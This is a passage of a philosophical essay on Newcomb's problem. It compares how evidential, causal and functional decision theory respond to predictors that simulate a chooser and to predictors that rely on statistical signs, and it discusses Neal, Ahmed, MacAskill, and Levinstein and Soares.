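Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to decisions, while CDT dismisses some relevant correlations as spurious. They admit that a full statement of FDT needs two things they don't supply. One is an account of what would follow if a function had an output that it logically cannot have. The other is a measure of how similar two algorithms must be for the output of one to count as settling the output of the other. Without that measure, it is hard to say what FDT recommends when a predictor models you only roughly.

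### One forecast for everybody

Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the forecast comes from statistics. He illustrates this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor estimates what share of a population one-boxes and makes the same forecast for every member, without examining anybody. If more than half one-box, every opaque box gets the million. Otherwise, they all stay empty. You know that the share is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

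With R at 0.8, there are two kinds of population you might belong to. Suppose each has 1,000 people.

| | Each one-boxer gets | Each two-boxer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people one-box, so the boxes are full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 200 people one-box, so the boxes are empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over both populations | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers within each population, but one-boxers get far more on average when the two populations are combined. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because most one-boxers are in the population where the opaque boxes are full, while most two-boxers are in the one where they are empty.

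If you think you are typical, your own choice is evidence about which population you are in. Before you choose, both are equally likely. A typical person one-boxes with probability R in a population where the boxes are full and 1 − R in one where they are empty. So if you one-box, the probability that your box is full is

0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

The same calculation gives 1 − R if you two-box. By the formulas of the standard problem, EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and CDT recommends taking both.

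Neal's set-up isn't quite a standard Newcomb problem, because in any one population the predictor is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other. But EDT depends on how probable you think it is that the prediction about you is right, and that probability can still be R. This requires that you don't know how your neighbours choose. Neal suggests drawing the participants from a population such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

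A one-boxer can reply that he doesn't know which population he belongs to, so he should use the average over both. The two-boxer will answer that his choice can't move him from one population to the other. Both positions are consistent, so the impersonal problem doesn't refute EDT. But it weakens one attraction of one-boxing, the feeling that the predictor has examined you and responded to what it found. Anyone who one-boxes in the standard problem because of that feeling should take both boxes here.

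Neal then returns to individual forecasts with a story about a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in diet, religion, reading and ancestry, and some of these differences affect how people approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, but you don't know whether it uses church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew all the causes linking your choice to the forecast, you would see that you should take both boxes. Because this is true whatever the causes are, he says, you should also take both when you don't know them. He suspects that people one-box because there are too many possible causes to picture, whereas the smoking lesion case has only two possibilities to consider.

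### Before and after the gene test

An evidentialist can accept that if you knew all the causes, you could work out the forecast, and that EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. He rejects only the last step, the inference that you should also take both boxes when you don't know the causes.

Pollock and Ahmed disagree about the same step in the case where the predictor reads a gene. Pollock infers that you should take both boxes without the test because you would take both whatever it revealed. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. In the passage Neal quotes, Ahmed admits that Pollock's inference would hold if a change in what your choice indicates mattered in practice only when you also learned something about the choice's effects. But he says that assuming this at the outset begs the question against EDT.

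Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument can't persuade someone who already accepts EDT. The drawback of his answer is that, at R = 0.9, EDT recommends refusing even a free test if wanting one is no sign of which variant you have. If someone were about to tell you the result anyway, EDT implies that you should be willing to pay up to $399,000 not to hear it, even though hearing it wouldn't change what is in the box. That amount is the difference between $900,000 for one-boxing without knowing the result and an average of $501,000 once you know it.

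The evidentialist can answer that, by the terms of the story, people who stay ignorant and take one box do average $900,000. The causalist's explanation is that nine in ten of them have the one-boxing variant and would have found the million even if they had taken both boxes. Under FDT you would pay nothing to stay ignorant here, since the gene doesn't compute your decision and you take both boxes with or without the test.

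Neal adds that the chance to take the test must be rare and must come by luck after the prediction. If many participants could take it, the statistics used to make the predictions would no longer match how people choose.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The evidentialist's main argument does not depend on how the predictor works. Neal quotes Ahmed and Price, who say that one-boxing has a better average return than two-boxing. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, as they assume, the averages are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. Neal observes that the argument applies equally at 51 per cent, where the averages are $510,000 and $491,000. These figures depend on R, M and K. If two predictors are equally accurate, and that accuracy applies to you, the evidentialist has no reason to treat them differently just because one studies brains and the other bowling scores.

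Philosophers name the argument after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer who claims to be the rational one: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Neal compares it with a non-smoker asking a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so smart. The smoker can answer that she has the lesion, through no fault of her own. A two-boxer facing a category predictor can likewise say that he belongs to a group for which the predictor leaves the box empty.

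The more common reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could do this. If it rewarded only people who always pick the alphabetically first act, nobody would conclude that those people decide well. But the two think such a predictor is unfair because it rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it expects, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

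This answer works well against a predictor that models your decision. It is much weaker against one that sorts people by nationality, because your disposition to take one box then has no effect on the prediction. If most people of your nationality take both boxes, the opaque box will probably be empty, however firmly you are disposed to take only that one.

Average winnings can't settle the matter by themselves. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the version with transparent boxes, in which almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. If wealth were the test of rationality, one-boxing would be rational there too, but EDT recommends taking both. An evidentialist has to say that the fair comparison is between people with the same evidence. Among people who can see $1 million, those who take both boxes leave richer. With an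 opaque box, nobody can see inside, so the comparison includes everyone and favours one-boxers.

Comparing only people with the same evidence can produce strange advice, as Levinstein and Soares show with a case they call XOR Blackmail. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says that he sent it because either there are no termites and you are going to pay, or there are termites and you aren't.

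Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose only $1,000, while those who refuse lose the million, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If one house in ten is infested, people who would refuse lose $100,000 on average, counting those who never get a letter, and people who would pay lose $100,900. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The predictor models your decision, and whether you get the letter depends on that decision, but whether your house has termites does not.

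Which kind of person comes out better off therefore depends on whom you count. Sjölander complains that writers, such as Levinstein and Soares, often claim one decision theory outperforms another without saying what performing well means. He measures a theory by the average payoff when a whole population follows it. By that measure, CDT does better than EDT against a predictor that uses only age, sex and education. Evidentialists reject the measure because it depends on what would happen if somebody changed how people decide, which is a causal question.

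### From reading a sign to modelling a person

Under FDT, you should take one box if the predictor models you and both boxes if it relies on a sign that correlates with your choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no sharp line between these two kinds of predictor.

MacAskill first points out that many predictors would give FDT no reason to recommend one-boxing. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor knows only which you are. Perhaps it has painted the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. These predictors could easily be better than chance, which is all that a conflict between EDT and CDT requires. But they don't run or represent your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines FDT, because its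 supporters use the appeal of one-boxing to motivate it, and that appeal never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

Abram Demski suggested that supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) could accept two-boxing in cases like the one where the predictor looks only at passports. This seems the better course for them. Some people favour one-boxing because they think the prediction responds to the kind of chooser they are. Schwarz's students, for example, argued that committing to one box would make the million likely to be there. People who reason this way have no obvious reason to take one box in the passport case.

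MacAskill also lists a predictor that knows how you acted in the past, but this case is less clear than he suggests. If you faced the same problem yesterday, with the same beliefs and goals, yesterday's choice was an output of your decision procedure. A record of that choice is like a slip of paper with a calculator's answer on it. Even national statistics could depend on your procedure to some extent, if many of your compatriots decide the way you do. Levinstein and Soares leave open how closely they would have to resemble you.

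MacAskill's objection about discontinuity compares two cases. In the first, a physical condition makes people one-box and also mechanically causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this condition like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. In the second, another agent looks for the condition and puts money in the opaque boxes of people who have it. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to switch to one box because somebody is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that an agent between the condition and the money should matter so much.

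Supporters can deny that it does. An agent who only checks for the condition isn't working out what you will decide, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition nothing relevant has changed. But this reply doesn't help with his other version, in which the condition becomes more complicated in small steps until it amounts to a model of you. At some step FDT has to switch from two boxes to one, and it is hard to believe that such a small physical change could make the difference.

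A common reply is that every theory that picks the best act has such switching points. EDT switches at an accuracy (R) of 0.5005, and nobody thinks this absurd. But the comparison isn't exact. At 0.5005 both acts are worth the same to an evidentialist, so a slight error about R costs almost nothing. If dependence is all or nothing, FDT's valuation jumps at the switching point. With R at 0.9, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $799,000 better.

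CDT can produce a jump of the same size. If you decide just before the predictor examines you, your decision may cause the forecast, but if you decide just after, it can't. A difference of a few seconds can then turn a gain of $799,000 into a loss of $1,000. Most people find this easier to accept because people already agree that causes come before their effects, but not on when one process models another.

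Supporters of FDT could remove the leap by treating dependence as a matter of probability. Let d be your probability that the forecast depends on your decision procedure, and suppose that otherwise it is fixed independently of it. One-boxing then gains

d(2R − 1)M − K

which rises steadily with d. At R = 0.9 it is positive when d is above 1 in 800, so you would one-box unless you were nearly certain that the predictor was only reading a sign.

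This works only if there is a fact for you to be uncertain about, and MacAskill doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has the same meaning on both, but the same thing if it has the opposite meaning on the foreign one. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machine itself determines which interpretation is right. If so, nothing in a predictor would determine whether it is running your algorithm, and FDT's advice would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. He says the best answer would be a convincing account of when two physical processes perform the same computation, but that most existing accounts allow one process to perform very many computations at once.

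### Does the causal verdict jump too?

The causal argument for one-boxing also depends on the prediction method, since it applies only if you might be the process the predictor runs. If q is your credence that you are that simulation, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is qM − (1 − q)K, where M is $1,000,000 and K is $1,000. This gain rises linearly from −$1,000 when q is zero to $499,500 when q is 1/2. The two acts are worth the same when q is 1/1,001, and one-boxing is better when q is higher.

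Whether this avoids MacAskill's objection depends on how q changes along his series of predictors. At one end is a list of nationalities, which you certainly aren't, and at the other is a detailed simulation of your thoughts, which you might be. You may believe that experience begins at a definite step in between, but because you don't know which, your credence q can grow gradually as the process becomes more like thinking. If you learned the exact step, q would jump from zero to 1/2 there, and the value of one-boxing would rise by $500,500.

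The causalist might claim an advantage here, because whether something has experience seems to be a real fact, unlike which algorithm a calculator runs. But Neal bases his version on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works. If MacAskill were right that nothing settles which computation a process performs, many functionalists would struggle to say what settles whether the simulation is conscious. They need some objective account of computation, which supporters of FDT could then try to use as well.

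Counting the people in your position raises similar difficulties. Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, contains one conscious being or two. The answer could change your credence that you are simulated, but would hardly lower it below one in a thousand, so it is unlikely to affect how many boxes you take.

### When you don't know the method

In practice you would rarely know how the predictor works, so suppose you give probability s to a predictor that runs one faithful simulation of you and 1 − s to a category predictor. To apply CDT, you have to turn s into q, and there are two common ways to do this.

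Cooper and colleagues discuss both for a predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you. They name the two after positions on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and has to say how likely each result is.

"Halfing" keeps the probability of each kind of predictor unchanged and splits the probability of a simulator equally between your being the real person and your being the simulation. The earlier threshold for s of about 1 in 500, or exactly 2/1,001, was calculated this way.

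"Thirding" gives extra weight to the simulator because it puts two people in your position instead of one. The real person facing a simulator and the simulation each get weight s, and the real person facing a category predictor gets 1 − s. The weights add up to 1 + s, so q is s/(1 + s). One-boxing then gains (sM − K)/(1 + s), and CDT recommends it when

s > K/M = 1/1,000

| Probability of a simulator (s) | Gain from one-boxing, halfing | Gain from one-boxing, thirding |
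|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −$750 | −$500 |
| 0.0015 | −$249 | $499 |
| 0.01 | $4,005 | $8,911 |
| 0.5 | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| 1 | $499,500 | $499,500 |

The two methods give different advice only when s is between about 0.001 and 0.002. In that range, thirding leads to the choice you would have wanted to commit to beforehand. If your commitment doesn't change the category predictor's statistics, committing to one-box costs you K in any case and gains you M if the predictor is a simulator, so you gain on average when sM > K. Cooper and colleagues cite a more general result by Piccione and Rubinstein, that when a problem's only unusual links are through exact copies of you, CDT combined with a form of thirding always permits the best policy.

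FDT also gives the threshold of 1 in 1,000, because the simulator's forecast depends on your decision procedure and the category predictor's doesn't. Under EDT, you would take one box at any s, as long as R applies to you under both methods.

CDT does not use R directly, but the predictor's record can still change CDT's advice by changing s. Suppose you start out thinking that there is 1 chance in 10,000 that the predictor simulates people, and that a simulator would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and a category predictor 90 per cent. At first CDT recommends two boxes. Each correct forecast you then hear about is slight evidence for simulation, and 22 in a row are enough to raise s above 1 in 1,000. If you divide your credence by halfing, you need 29. One early mistake would far outweigh such a run of correct forecasts, because you think a category predictor is a thousand times as likely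 to make one.
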